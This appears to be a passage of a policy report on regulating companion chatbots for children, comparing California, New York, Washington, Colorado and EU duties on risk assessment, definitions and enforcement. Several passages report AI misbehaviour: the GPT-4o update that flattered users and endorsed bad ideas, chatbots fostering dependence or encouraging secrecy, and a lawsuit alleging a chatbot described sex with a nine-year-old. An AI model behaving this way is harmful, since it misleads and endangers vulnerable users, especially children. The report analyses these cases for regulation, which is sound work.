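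The extra reduction was roughly 30%, but it lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or their planning may have become routine. If they ran out of cheap improvements, chatbot assessments might stay useful for longer, because each new model brings new faults. If planning became routine, frequent chatbot releases could make the problem worse, since a team that writes an assessment every two months will be tempted to copy the last one.

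*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found a smaller effect for the same kind of state programme. Releases fell by about 12% on average, with a 24% fall in states that adopted programmes early and only 5% in those that adopted them late. The early states may have cared more about pollution and enforced their programmes more strictly. If so, a state that copies the law without the enforcement should expect a smaller reduction.

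Plants reported these figures themselves, and only if they used more than a threshold amount of a chemical. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,900 pounds stops reporting, and its releases seem to fall to zero although it still pollutes almost as much. The EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that included Bennear's research, estimates that this effect could explain up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. That estimate covers only Massachusetts and doesn't refute Bennear's comparison, but her data came from a reporting system with similar thresholds.

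*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that plants responded to filing fees and penalties for not reporting only when the chemical was easy for regulators to monitor. By analogy, chatbot operators will take more care to show required hotline messages than to prevent users' growing dependence, which is harder to monitor.

The EPA report also describes a model that predicts when required planning should be more cost-effective than other regulation. Like Coglianese and Lazer, the model favours planning when companies differ and results are hard to measure. It adds two conditions, both of which companion chatbots meet: conventional rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and the size of the risk is uncertain. But a factory's plan may pay for itself because using less of a chemical means buying less of it, whereas an operator that makes its chatbot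 less habit-forming may lose subscribers.

Reviews of the wider evidence are cautious. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that planning duties can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection. It describes research on paper mills in which managers ranged from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic duties. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) finds that many flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree". The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* notes a lack of systematic research on which types of regulation work for which problems. This evidence supports adding risk assessments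 to design rules, but it gives a legislature little reason to rely on risk assessments alone.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI tools since 2023, and the results have been much worse. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit's results.

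The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool selects 60% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio, but not to fix the tool or stop using it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some used no such software and others could decide that theirs didn't substantially assist a decision. Employers could make that judgement privately, so an outsider who found no audit couldn't tell an exempt company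 from one that had ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on hiring software. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement relied partly on complaints from job applicants, who often can't tell that software rejected them.

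SB 1119 avoids some of these mistakes. An operator that admits children can't escape the assessment by deciding that its chatbot only assists a human, and it has to act on the risks it finds. But the operator decides whether an update is substantial and whether the risk to children has increased, and the public won't see either decision.

### Risk assessments by large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent for SB 1119 because it covers harm to children from products designed to hold their attention. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess systemic risks every year, and again before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also mitigate the risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, send their reports to the European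 Commission, and publish them with redactions.

A stand-alone companion app is usually too small to qualify, but a large social network's assessment can cover a chatbot built into the network. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding features of its chatbot Grok, after users generated sexualised images of real people.

Companies published their first DSA assessments in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology Europe, reviewed them in March 2025. The groups found that companies focused on what users post and paid less attention to risks from the design of their own services, such as recommendation systems. The assessments also contained little data on whether mitigations worked. These groups campaign for more disclosure, and the companies may have told the Commission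 more than they told the public. Still, the companies' incentives would lead us to expect this focus on posts, because companies can blame users for harmful posts but not for a harmful recommendation system that they built and often earn revenue from.

In preliminary findings in February 2026, the Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok, concluding that the company hadn't adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users. The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night, though it had the data to investigate them.

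An earlier case involving TikTok shows the same duty working well. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme because it might be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok paused the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Because the assessment was missing, the Commission could act on a clear violation before anyone had proved that the rewards harmed children. California's attorney general could use SB 1119 in a similar way against an operator that released a new chatbot without an assessment.

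The system is expensive. In its letter opposing an earlier version of SB 1119, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that companies audited under the DSA had spent millions of dollars on outside fees, competed for a small pool of qualified auditors, and had to begin the next audit as soon as one ended. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for such audits, so it has reason to stress the cost, but its complaint about yearly audits is plausible. SB 1119's two-year cycle and revenue exemption largely address it.

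### Whether companies will find the risks that matter

Critics of assessment duties argue that if a company defines its own risks, it will choose ones it can easily manage and then document them at length. The platform reports give this argument considerable support. Defenders reply that no legislature can list the risks of a product that doesn't exist yet, and that only its developer can study it before release.

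OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives some support to both sides. In 2025 the company withdrew part of an update four days after release because the model had become too flattering, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and user trials looked good, so it released the update. Insiders noticed the problem first, as the defenders would expect, but in its formal process OpenAI gave more weight to signs that users liked the product.

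An assessment under SB 1119 might have helped, because the company would have had to record how it evaluated psychological harm to children. Somebody might then have noticed that no test covered flattery. But the company could equally have reported the good results and left out the testers' unease, since the act doesn't require operators to record dissent.

The defenders' claim is also too broad. Outsiders can often discover a new behaviour once a chatbot is public. Academic researchers measured sycophancy and human-like behaviour without help from the developers. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out how often a behaviour occurs among real users and what happens to those users afterwards. For example, only OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning, because only it had their conversations.

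Companies have an informational advantage after release, which is when SB 1119 requires the least of their assessments. The act requires an assessment before release and then nothing until the next audit, unless the operator makes a substantial change. Article 9 of the EU AI Act is better in this respect because it requires providers to update their assessments with what they learn from actual use.

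The California Chamber of Commerce warned that companies would write less candid assessments if these became "fodder for litigation". The final act doesn't make operators publish their assessments, which removes part of the problem. But a family that sues may still obtain them through the courts, and a jury could then read an engineer's warning that a feature may make lonely children dependent.

Keeping findings completely secret would be a poor solution, since it would also protect an operator that found a serious risk and ignored it. A legislature could instead count it in an operator's favour if the operator promptly tried to fix a newly discovered problem and documented the attempt. This would reward operators for looking for risks without excusing those that did nothing about them.

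### What separates a real assessment from a formality

The table compares four features that affect whether an assessment changes anything.

| Duty | Risks the law names | Pass mark set before testing | Duty to act on the findings | Outsiders who see the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Four broad harms to children | None | Reasonable mitigation | Auditors of large operators |
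| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, chosen by the provider | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Harm to the people affected | None | Describe the planned response | A national authority receives the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code | Four systemic risks, plus others the developer finds | Yes, chosen by the developer | Mitigate systemic risks | The AI Office and, usually, external evaluators |
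| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | None | None | The auditor; the public sees a summary |
| Digital Services Act | Several, including harm to minors and to users' well-being | None | Reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation | The Commission, auditors and, with redactions, the public |

A law that names specific risks keeps companies from overlooking the inconvenient ones. California could require every assessment to cover emotional dependence, long conversations and late-night use, while still leaving operators to look for other risks. An auditor could tell if an assessment omitted one of these subjects, whereas a broad term like "severe psychological harm" lets the operator decide what to look for.

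Setting a pass mark before testing matters because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. If an operator commits in writing to delay a release when more than 1% of conversations discourage a child from seeking help, and the result is 3%, it must either delay the release or break its commitment. The operator can still choose a lenient pass mark, but an auditor can compare it with those of other companies.

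Someone outside the company also needs to test the product. Coglianese and Lazer point out that US food inspectors can read a meat plant's safety plan and all its records, and take their own samples. The plant doesn't need approval for the plan in advance, so the checks don't hold up production. SB 1119's auditors have access to the records but no duty to test the product.

An auditor could inexpensively check an operator's reported figures by sampling its chatbot. If an operator reports that its chatbot encourages secrecy in 0.5% of test conversations, an auditor who runs 1,000 new conversations of the same kind should expect about five failures. If the operator's figure is right, 15 or more failures would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in 4,000. An auditor who found 15 would therefore have good evidence that the operator's tests were too easy or that the chatbot had changed since.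 The auditor only has to find out whether the operator's measurements can be reproduced, not settle what harms children, which the California Chamber of Commerce reasonably considers beyond an auditing firm's expertise.

Coglianese and Nash add that the results of planning duties depend on whether companies must carry out their plans and how much information they share with outsiders. A simple way to check whether companies carry out their plans is to look for decisions that an assessment changed, such as a delayed release or an abandoned feature. If an operator has completed twenty assessments without changing anything, either its chatbots are very safe or its tests are too weak to find problems. SB 1119 already requires operators to document their mitigations, but a regulator could learn more by asking which of them the operator had planned before the assessment began.

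## What happens to each duty when the model or the law changes

When an operator updates its chatbot, it has to work out whether each law still covers the product and whether the update triggers any new duty. Legislatures also change the duties, and so far politics and missing technical standards have ended or delayed more of them than new models have.

### Which products the definitions cover

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, a law firm's summary of SB 243, describes a system that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and address a user's social or emotional needs. SB 1119 uses the same definition. Washington's definition requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship. Mayer Brown (2026) calls it similar to SB 243's, and most products should meet both definitions or neither.

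The main test in S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), refers only to "ongoing, adaptive responses", not to relationships.

Under the Californian and Washington definitions, most of the difficult cases probably depend on whether the chatbot has memory, because one that forgets every conversation, as ChatGPT did in early 2023, can hardly sustain a relationship. A lifelike voice makes an assistant seem more human but doesn't give it memory. An assistant that gains memory may therefore count as a companion under these laws, even if most people still use it for tasks such as spreadsheets.

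The table gives the likely answer for several products. A court could disagree about some of them.

| Product | New York Article 47 | California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Washington HB 2225 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant without memory | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| The same assistant with a lifelike voice | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| The same assistant with memory | Only if it also asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a personal dialogue | Probably | Probably | Yes |
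| Shop chatbot that can discuss only orders | No | No | No | No |
| Shop chatbot that remembers customers and will discuss anything | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if its replies are likely to stir emotions | Yes |
| Dedicated companion app | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These definitions differ in what an operator would have to change to escape the law. Under Article 47, it could remove any one of three features. In California or Washington, it would probably have to remove memory, which many users value. Under S9051B, it would have to prevent the chatbot from discussing anything outside a narrow purpose, and few companies would do that to a general assistant.

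Washington almost adopted a definition that companies could easily avoid. The original bill used the same tests as Article 47, including unprompted emotional questions, and a later version still covered a companion only if it showed every behaviour on a list. Legislators dropped the list before passing the act. In California, a broadband trade association opposing AB 1988 called the state's definition too broad and recommended New York's, presumably the one in Article 47, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

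Because California's definition is based on ability, it also continues to cover a chatbot whose operator follows SB 1119's requirement that memory be off by default for children. A parent can turn memory back on, so the chatbot is still *able* to sustain a relationship. If the definition depended on the features in use, complying with the memory rule could take the chatbot outside the law. An operator that built a separate children's edition with no memory at all would have a better argument that the law doesn't apply.

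Ordinary business chatbots may also fall under these laws as they improve. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that a company trying to build brand loyalty through a chatbot "may easily stray" into the companion category. LexBlog argues that Washington's definition could cover many common chatbots.

Washington's exemptions limit that risk. The state's act exempts a customer-service bot unless it both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir emotions. Suppose an airline's chatbot remembers that a customer was flying to a funeral and asks how she is coping when she next books a flight. The airline probably loses the exemption, even though it never set out to build a companion.

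Colorado starts from a broad definition and then exempts some products. Tobey and colleagues list Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as states that cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". One Colorado exemption is for output on a "narrow and discrete topic", a phrase that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked the state to clarify.

The August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law give simple menu-based and scripted bots as examples of exempt products, provided they can't produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide. A shop that replaces its scripted bot with a general language model would therefore probably lose the exemption, however it describes the product.

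A broad definition suits light duties better than intrusive ones. If a law wrongly covers a spreadsheet assistant, requiring an AI notice imposes almost no burden, and requiring crisis referrals may help someone. But banning the assistant from remembering a child's dyslexia would harm the child. New York got this backwards by applying its broadest definition to its most intrusive duties and leaving the AI notice under its narrowest.

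### Which updates trigger a new duty

SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before an operator releases a substantially modified chatbot. The text published by CalMatters defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

Risk isn't part of that test. An update that makes a chatbot much better at algebra probably qualifies, while a slight change of tone might not, even though it may matter far more to a lonely child.

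The act also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare the update with. Suppose a chatbot overpraises weak homework in 10% of test conversations, and each of the next twelve monthly updates adds two percentage points. No single update looks material, but after a year the rate is 34%. Comparing each update with the last version the operator assessed would reveal the increase. A court might read the act as requiring that comparison, but an operator that compares each update only with the previous month's version has a plausible defence.

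Many small companion apps rent a model from a larger developer. The operator must finish assessing a modified chatbot before offering it, so if the developer changes the model without warning, the operator is already offering a chatbot it hasn't assessed. It can avoid this by choosing a fixed version of the model, but only until the developer retires that version.

Under Colorado's draft, the attorney general would consider whether an operator's safeguards still worked after it updated the model, added features or altered its safety systems when judging whether it took "reasonable measures" against simulated emotional dependence in minors. A safeguard that fails after one small update would count against the operator, as would one that weakens over a year of small updates, so the draft avoids the question of what counts as a substantial change. For sexual content, the statute requires "technically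 feasible" measures, and the attorney general would also consider whether advances in technology call for reassessing what is feasible. A filter that was too slow in 2027 might be fast enough in 2028, and the duty would then become stricter without any amendment.

The weakness of these factors is that the attorney general weighs them after something has gone wrong. They don't require an operator to run a specific test before a given release, so an operator that never tests may face no consequences if nothing goes wrong. California's trigger is vaguer about which updates matter but stricter about when the work must happen. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a short, fixed set of tests before every update and a full assessment whenever the results change by more than a stated amount.

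The EU's heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can calculate this figure before release, so the threshold is much easier to apply than a "materially changes" standard. But it measures the size of the training run, and a model's behaviour can change while that figure stays the same.

If a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, an update that uses another 10²² adds 0.05% to the total, yet it could transform the model's personality. The developer's own duties are largely unaffected, because the model is already over the threshold and the duty to assess its risks continues. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, however, a company that modifies somebody else's model, such as a companion app maker retraining this one, normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the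 original computing power. Here that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than the maker of a small app could afford.

More efficient training can also let capable models fall below the threshold. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model as capable as that 2 × 10²⁵ model will take only 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train two years later, half the threshold. The Commission must first notice the problem, but it can then use other grounds to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold without a new act of the EU legislature.

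### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

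Almost none of the duties in this report applied at the time. New York's first companion law took effect more than six months later. Article 5 of the EU AI Act had applied since February, but its ban on manipulation covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Flattery that a developer introduced by mistake doesn't fit that description well.

The table shows how each duty would treat the same update if it were live for four days, assuming that the law covers ChatGPT.

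| Duty | Applies from | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices, in the states and under EU Article 50 | Between November 2025 and January 2027 | None, because the notice stays the same |
| Crisis referral | Between November 2025 and July 2027 | Helps only users who express suicidal thoughts |
| New York's ban on flattery | 1 January 2027 | Breach as soon as the chatbot flatters a minor or a user whose age the operator hasn't checked |
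| Washington's measures against excessive praise of minors | 1 January 2027 | Depends on whether the praise was "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" |
| Colorado's measures against simulated dependence | 1 January 2027 | Counts against the operator if its safeguards stopped working |
| California's measures against excessive flattery of children | 1 July 2027 | The lack of a sycophancy test would be evidence against the operator |
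| California's time limits | 1 July 2027 | By default, no child could use the chatbot for more than eight hours over the four days |
| California's risk assessment | 1 July 2027 | Required before release, if the update was a substantial modification |
| California's audits | First due by 1 January 2029 | Too late, unless the operator's own assessment had shown an increased risk |
| Yearly referral reports | 2027 | Four days make up about 1% of the yearly total |
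| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | January 2026 and January 2027 | None, because they cover catastrophic risk |
| EU Article 9 | December 2027 for most high-risk systems | None, because ChatGPT isn't normally a high-risk system |
| EU Article 27 | December 2027 | None, unless a covered organisation uses ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose |
| EU Article 55 | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | Probably none, unless the developer treats flattery as a systemic risk |

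The laws now in force would still do little about this update. New York's Article 47 applies only to chatbots that ask unprompted emotional questions, so it may not cover ChatGPT. The duties that deal with flattery begin in 2027, and nearly all of them protect only minors, so the state laws would do very little for adults.

California's risk assessment depends on the operator recognising a substantial modification, even though it looks like the best protection because it comes before release. OpenAI had expected this change to be subtle, so it could have decided in good faith that no assessment was necessary. Only the right test would have shown that the update changed the chatbot materially, and the assessment is meant to make the operator run such tests.

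Withdrawing a bad update also materially changes the chatbot's performance, so the definition, read literally, might require another assessment before the operator can return to the old version, which would be absurd in an emergency. The operator could presumably rely on its earlier assessment of that version, if there was one, but an express exception for withdrawals would be safer.

Washington's wording raises a question about intent. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of praise, but it didn't set out to make anyone emotionally attached. A prosecutor could still argue that a system trained to win approval produces praise "designed" to keep people using it. New York's ban applies regardless of intent, so the case is simple to bring, but the operator is liable even for a mistake it corrected within days.

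Some exemptions in Colorado's draft depend on whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship", and one factor in deciding this is whether its training promoted or "failed to address" sycophantic behaviour. An update like GPT-4o's could therefore help bring a previously exempt service under the law. No other definition compared here refers to sycophancy.

Public complaints ended the episode faster than any of these duties would have. The complaints worked because the flattery was so blatant that users filled social media with screenshots of it. If an update had made the model agree with users only slightly more often, few people would have noticed, and the operator would have needed its own tests to detect the change.

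### Who can revise a duty

An outdated duty does less damage if somebody can change it without waiting for the legislature. New York's attorney general can issue regulations banning further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors about the chatbot. For example, if operators introduced an avatar that wept whenever a child closed the app, the attorney general could ban it.

The attorney general can add features to the list, but the act contains no express power to remove any. The office can also make rules "necessary to effectuate and enforce" the act, and could perhaps use this power to define flattery narrowly enough to permit ordinary praise. It probably couldn't use either power against a new harm that involves neither companionship nor deception, such as a lottery-style reward for long sessions. Colorado's statute restricts such rewards for minors, but New York's has no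 provision that names them.

Colorado's attorney general can revise more of the state's law. The office's rulemaking notice (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) cites a discretionary power to make rules for the whole part of the code that contains the chatbot law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* adds that the chatbot law doesn't require any rules but lets the office decide which extra metrics operators must report. Colorado could therefore require a comparable estimate of missed suicidal users without amending its law, while California would have to amend SB 243.

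The attorney general's office published its draft rules on 11 August 2026, 143 days before they are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed several changes in a revised draft of 6 October but complained that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

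The complaint about the promise is fair, since a company can't plan around a prosecutor's current intentions. But twelve months is a long time for chatbots, because an operator might replace its model several times before a rule written for the first version took effect. Colorado could set an early date for simple measures such as notices and a later one for measures that take months of testing. Crenshaw also suggested staged dates, as a fallback.

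California left more of the updating to its legislature. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to write regulations on auditors' ethics, eligibility and procedures by 2028. The enacted version has no such requirement. It also contains no express power to revise its fourteen listed behaviours or the one-hour session limit, so legislators will have to update those.

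The EU has more ways to revise a duty, and they trade speed against legal force:

- Commission guidelines are quick to change but don't bind the courts.
- A code of practice can go into much more detail than the Act, as the one for general-purpose models does, but developers choose whether to sign it.
- Technical standards translate a broad duty into tests and procedures. A company that follows an officially recognised standard benefits from a legal presumption that it complies. Standards bodies work slowly, however, and they missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act.
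- Amendments can change anything, including the dates, but need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

New York could still narrow the flattery ban or add a safety exception to the memory rule through a chapter amendment, which the governor and legislature normally agree on. That would be quicker than an ordinary bill, but they negotiate largely in private, so outsiders have little chance to comment.

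### Why duties have changed so far

SB 243's rules for minors took effect on 1 January 2026. Just over eight months later, California enacted SB 1119, which deletes them.

The replacement may leave a six-month gap in the rules for minors. California statutes passed in an ordinary session normally take effect on the following 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for deleting the old rules, but the new duties towards children start on 1 July 2027. From January to June, neither act would specifically require operators to remind a known minor to take a break or to limit sexual content for that minor. Operators would still need a crisis protocol and would still have to give the AI notice to anyone the chatbot would mislead.

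SB 1119's section on determining users' ages has no delayed start date either, so operators may have to find out which users are children six months before most of the rules for children begin.

Another bill, SB 300, would amend the same section of SB 243 and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. When two acts from the same year amend one section, the later one normally prevails, so SB 300 could have closed the gap if it became law after SB 1119. The gap may not matter much in practice, because large operators will need similar safeguards in Oregon and Washington from 1 January and have little reason to switch them off in California.

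The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a second 2025 bill, AB 1064, as complementary to SB 243, but Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. SB 1119 largely finished what supporters of stronger protection had already tried to do, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0. No new model had made SB 243's rules for minors obsolete, so it's fair to attribute SB 1119 to politics, though supporters could add that another year of lawsuits had strengthened their case.

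Colorado's 2024 AI Act did not last nearly as long. According to Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. It also required risk management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and in March a working group convened by the governor proposed replacing it with narrower disclosure and notice duties, according to the AI Law Wiki.

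In April Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case led to a suspension of enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act before it took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the old law in *A view from DC* as "never implemented".

No company ever had to complete an assessment under Colorado's law, so its repeal isn't evidence that assessments don't work. It does show that expensive process duties can attract organised opposition before anyone has benefited from them. Colorado's politicians still supported some AI regulation. Polis signed the chatbot law, which includes design rules for children, 15 days after signing the repeal. The attorney general's draft then brought back some of the repealed approach for chatbots by treating testing, monitoring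 and records as evidence of reasonable measures.

In the EU, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

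The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. This was a real problem because a provider can't easily tell from the Act how accurate a hiring tool must be or how thoroughly to test it, whereas it can follow the rule on AI notices by adding a sentence to a screen. Pressure from European governments and companies, which wanted lighter regulation to help them compete, also contributed to the delay. The lack of standards explains why the high-risk duties were vulnerable to that pressure and the AI notice wasn't.

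| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| EU bans on "nudifier" apps and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material | Technology, since image generators had made such material easy to produce |
| New York's wider definition in S9051B | Partly technology, since general assistants had begun to do what companion apps do |
| Replacement of SB 243's rules for minors | Politics |
| Repeal of Colorado's 2024 duties of care and assessment | Politics, including business opposition |
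| Postponement of the EU's high-risk duties | Missing standards, then politics |

Politics affected the timing of even those changes that technology had partly prompted. Levy notes that Hochul signed S9051B while campaigning for reelection, six days before the vote. MultiState had pointed out that she could sign popular bills before election day and leave controversial ones until afterwards.

This record only partly fits regulation theory, which predicts that legislatures will revise definitions and lists of behaviours more often than notice intervals, because model updates don't affect how time is measured. New York did widen its definition. But California also dropped its fixed three-hour reminder for minors, which should have been among the most durable rules. The new one-hour limit on children's sessions made that reminder largely unnecessary.

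## Enforcement and challenges in court

A legal duty protects people only if someone can prove a breach and the courts don't strike the duty down. As of early December 2026, the chatbot statutes had barely been tested on either point. States were suing chatbot companies under older consumer protection laws, and technology companies were challenging social media laws that resemble the chatbot laws in important ways.

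### Finding and proving a breach

An investigator can check whether a chatbot gives the AI notice New York requires by opening an account and screen-recording a conversation for a little over three hours. If the chatbot meets the statute's definition, a recording without the notice is nearly enough to prove a violation.

A missing crisis referral is nearly as easy to record, but under New York's "reasonable efforts" standard the attorney general would also want the operator's protocol, its test results and probably an expert on suicide screening. A child's chat history is more likely than a short test to show banned behaviours, because some may appear only after weeks of use. S9051B requires the attorney general to run a complaints website, where parents can submit such a history.

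A prosecutor can easily establish whether a risk assessment exists. Showing that it is poor takes the underlying test records and an expert who can testify to what a competent operator would have tested. Companion chatbots have no settled professional standard for testing, so the operator can hire an expert who disagrees. Prosecutors will probably start with operators that did no assessment. Similarly, anyone can see that a report or published policy is missing, but proving one false usually takes internal records or an employee willing to talk.

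SB 243 gives a claim to a person who suffers an injury as a result of a violation, according to Morrison Foerster, so private plaintiffs must prove both the violation and that it caused their injury. Suppose an operator lets a user it knows is 15 chat for four hours without the three-hour reminder, and he harms himself that night. His family could use the logs to prove the breach, but they would also have to show that a reminder would have made a difference, and the research on reminders offers little support for that. Their case would be much stronger if he had mentioned suicide and the chatbot hadn't referred him to a crisis line.

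Notices therefore suit enforcement by an attorney general, who can seek a penalty without showing that the missing notice hurt anyone.

### What a breach costs

The EU figures come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies |
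| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; families have no claim over an inaccurate safety policy | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 50 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
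| EU AI Act, Article 27 | National authorities | Left to each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The higher of the two EU figures normally applies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies that breach Articles 5, 9 or 50.

Suppose an operator fails to show required notices for 30 days, and 2,000 of the users affected are children. If New York's penalty applies once a day to the operator as a whole, the maximum is $450,000, however many people missed the notice. That is about 24 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but nearly half the annual revenue of an app that earns $1 million. Under SB 1119, the maximum would be $10 million for negligence or $30 million for an intentional violation. In the EU, the maximum would be about $300 million for the large company and about $30,000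 for the small one.

S9051B's penalty is harder to predict because the act doesn't explain how to count violations. In the earlier example, an operator had 500,000 users it hadn't shown to be adults, and one banned reply in a million meant 50 breaches a month. If a court counts replies, the maximum penalty for a month's breaches is $1.25 million. But the act makes it unlawful to "provide" unsafe features "to a covered user", so a court could count users instead. If the operator provided the feature to all 500,000, the maximum would be $12.5 billion. A court is unlikely to impose that much, but the range gives the attorney general a lot of leverage in settlement talks.

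Companies may worry more about the other remedies. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to take an operator's profits from a violation and to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". The act also voids contract terms that waive liability. It defines a "responsible party" to include individuals who control an operator's compliance, but no later clause uses the term, so the definition appears to be left over from an earlier draft.

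According to Bot Mutiny, the earlier draft also let injured users sue for punitive damages, whereas the signed version leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone. This protects operators from many lawsuits over harmless flattery, but it also means that a family can't enforce the law itself if the attorney general has other priorities.

Financial penalties have limited force against a company that can't pay. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, is in bankruptcy. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general has asked the court to require child-safety and privacy protections in any sale. They warned that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.

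### Lawsuits and inquiries so far

At least one private lawsuit seems to rely on a chatbot statute. In the first week of December 2026, a Californian mother sued Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a companion app. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, where a chatbot posing as a classmate described having sex with the girl (Barmann, 2026, *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*). Her claims are negligence, product liability and a violation of California's chatbot law, presumably SB 243.

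SB 243's duties towards children apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The girl allegedly indicated early in the chat that she was under 13, so the court may have to decide whether a company "knows" what a child has typed to its software. The act's limits on sexual content cover only explicit visual material and statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct, so a written role play might fall outside them. SB 1119's list, which includes simulating romantic interest, fits these facts better but doesn't apply until July 2027.

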